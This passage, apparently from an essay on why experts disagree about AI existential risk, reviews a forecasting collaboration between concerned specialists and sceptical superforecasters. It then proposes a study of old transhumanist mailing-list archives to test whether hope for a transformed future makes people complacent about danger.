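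The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a more demanding test of whether information can end the disagreement. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 "skeptics", mainly superforecasters. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

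Neither group moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap, or one percentage point. The groups were much closer on a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go wrong.

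Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that the groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. A sceptic may say that human extinction has never happened, so anyone who predicts it needs extraordinary evidence. A concerned person may answer that building something cleverer than ourselves is so plainly dangerous that its builders should have to prove it safe. When people start this far apart, the same evidence can widen the gap between their estimates. By Bayes' rule, evidence strong enough to raise one person's estimate of the risk from 20 percent to 50 percent would raise another's from 0.12 percent to just under 0.5 percent.

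Two honest people could study the same facts for months and still disagree, without hope misleading either of them. Their disagreement could come from differences in judgement, experience or training rather than from motive. The sceptics in this project were chosen for their forecasts, and nothing suggests that they wanted a transformed future more than the concerned group did.

But a difference in worldview does not rule out hope as a cause, because hope could influence which worldview a person finds natural. Researchers could test for this by asking the same people about equally strange predictions that they would welcome. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that AI will kill everyone by 2060 should demand the same for the claim that it will cure ageing by then. If accelerationists as a group are strict about the first claim and lenient about the second, while people with little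 interest in living longer treat the two alike, a general view about the burden of proof would not explain the accelerationists' leniency. The same test could show whether risk advocates believe bad news more readily than good news.

### A study of the old mailing lists

Experiments last minutes, but the history of the split between AI risk advocates and accelerationists spans decades. Krizan and Windschitl noted that studies measuring the same people's wishes and expectations several times could help show which comes first, but that few exist. Researchers could do such a study retrospectively, using the archives of the Extropians list and of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded in 2001 for discussing the singularity. These archives preserve much of what transhumanists wrote before they knew which camp they would end up in.

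The researchers would first list everyone who began posting in the years with complete archives. They would then draw perhaps 1,000 names at random, regardless of later fame. For each person, they would collect every post about the future of technology and group the posts into six-month periods, starting from the person's first post.

Coders would give each post four separate scores:

- how much the writer wants a transformed future
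- how attainable the writer thinks it is
- how probable the writer thinks a disaster is
- what the writer does, or proposes to do, about the danger

The main analysis should use only the score for wanting, because anyone who comes to expect a catastrophe must also think a wonderful future is harder to attain, whether or not their wishes influence their beliefs.

The coders should not know who wrote a post, when it was written, or what became of the writer. Different people should score hope and danger, so that nobody who has just marked a post as hopeful then looks for complacency in it. Removing names and dates will not disguise a writer as distinctive as Yudkowsky, so coders should also guess the author of each post, and the researchers should repeat the analysis without the posts that coders recognised. A language model could score the posts much faster, but it would be hard to keep blind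 because it would probably have learned from its training data which members became risk advocates.

The researchers would also have to follow people who left. They could search for later writing on SL4, LessWrong and personal blogs, and send a short questionnaire to anyone whose later writing they can't find. It should ask only for present views, since people remember their old opinions badly. Some of those who left will have died or will refuse to answer. The researchers could calculate the results twice, first assuming that all the missing people became calmer and then that they all became more alarmed. If the two results point in opposite directions, the study has lost too many people to answer the question.

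The main comparison would be within each person:

later change in perceived danger = *b* × earlier change in wanting + change shared by everyone in that period + chance

Using changes removes the direct influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as a lifelong tendency to worry. The shared term removes the effect of news that influenced every member equally. If *b* were −3 percentage points, someone whose wanting score rose by two points would later put the danger 6 percentage points lower than they otherwise would have.

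The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Hope makes people complacent | Wanting rises first, then perceived danger or effort falls, with no new argument in between |
| Hope has no effect | Changes in wanting do not predict later changes in perceived danger or effort |
| Hope makes people vigilant | Wanting rises first, then perceived danger or effort rises |
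| Fear weakens hope | Perceived danger rises first, then wanting falls |
| The membership changed | The list's averages change, but individual members' scores do not |

More than one of these could be true. For example, fear and hope could weaken each other, and the membership could change at the same time.

Researchers could also use the lists to compare members' views of different technologies, since members discussed several dangerous ones. Suppose one member longs for molecular nanotechnology and cares little about AI, while another feels the reverse. If hope makes people complacent, each should worry less about the dangers of the technology they want. Comparing a member's views of two technologies in the same month would also remove the effect of passing moods that change how they see every danger. Researchers would have to allow for expertise, since people usually know most about the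 technology they like best.

Researchers could also look for events that change what a person wants without providing evidence about AI. A member whose parent dies may want a cure for ageing more than before. If the complacency argument is right, this member will start to play down the danger of an AI that might provide the cure. But grief can also make people more fearful, and members who wrote about a bereavement may differ from those who kept it private.

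The greatest practical difficulty may be finding enough usable posts. If changes in wanting and later changes in perceived danger had a true correlation of −0.2, the researchers would need about 190 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. But scores based on a few emails contain a lot of error, and the difference between two such scores contains more. If half the variation in each measured change were error, the measured correlation would shrink to −0.1, and the researchers would need about 780 people. Thousands subscribed to the Extropians list, but many may have posted only a few times, and only some of the rest will have written about both their hopes and the dangers in several periods.

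Some confounds would remain even with enough people. A new job or group of friends could change someone's wishes first and their sense of danger a few months later. Someone could also hear an argument in private that never appears in the archive. Members may have hidden their fears on a list that advertised "dynamic optimism" and then expressed them freely on SL4, so their views could seem to have changed when they had only switched lists. Coders can record jobs, friends and arguments only when people mention them. The sample would also exclude subscribers who read the lists but never posted, along with Verdon, Andreessen and anyone else who came to accelerationism by another route.
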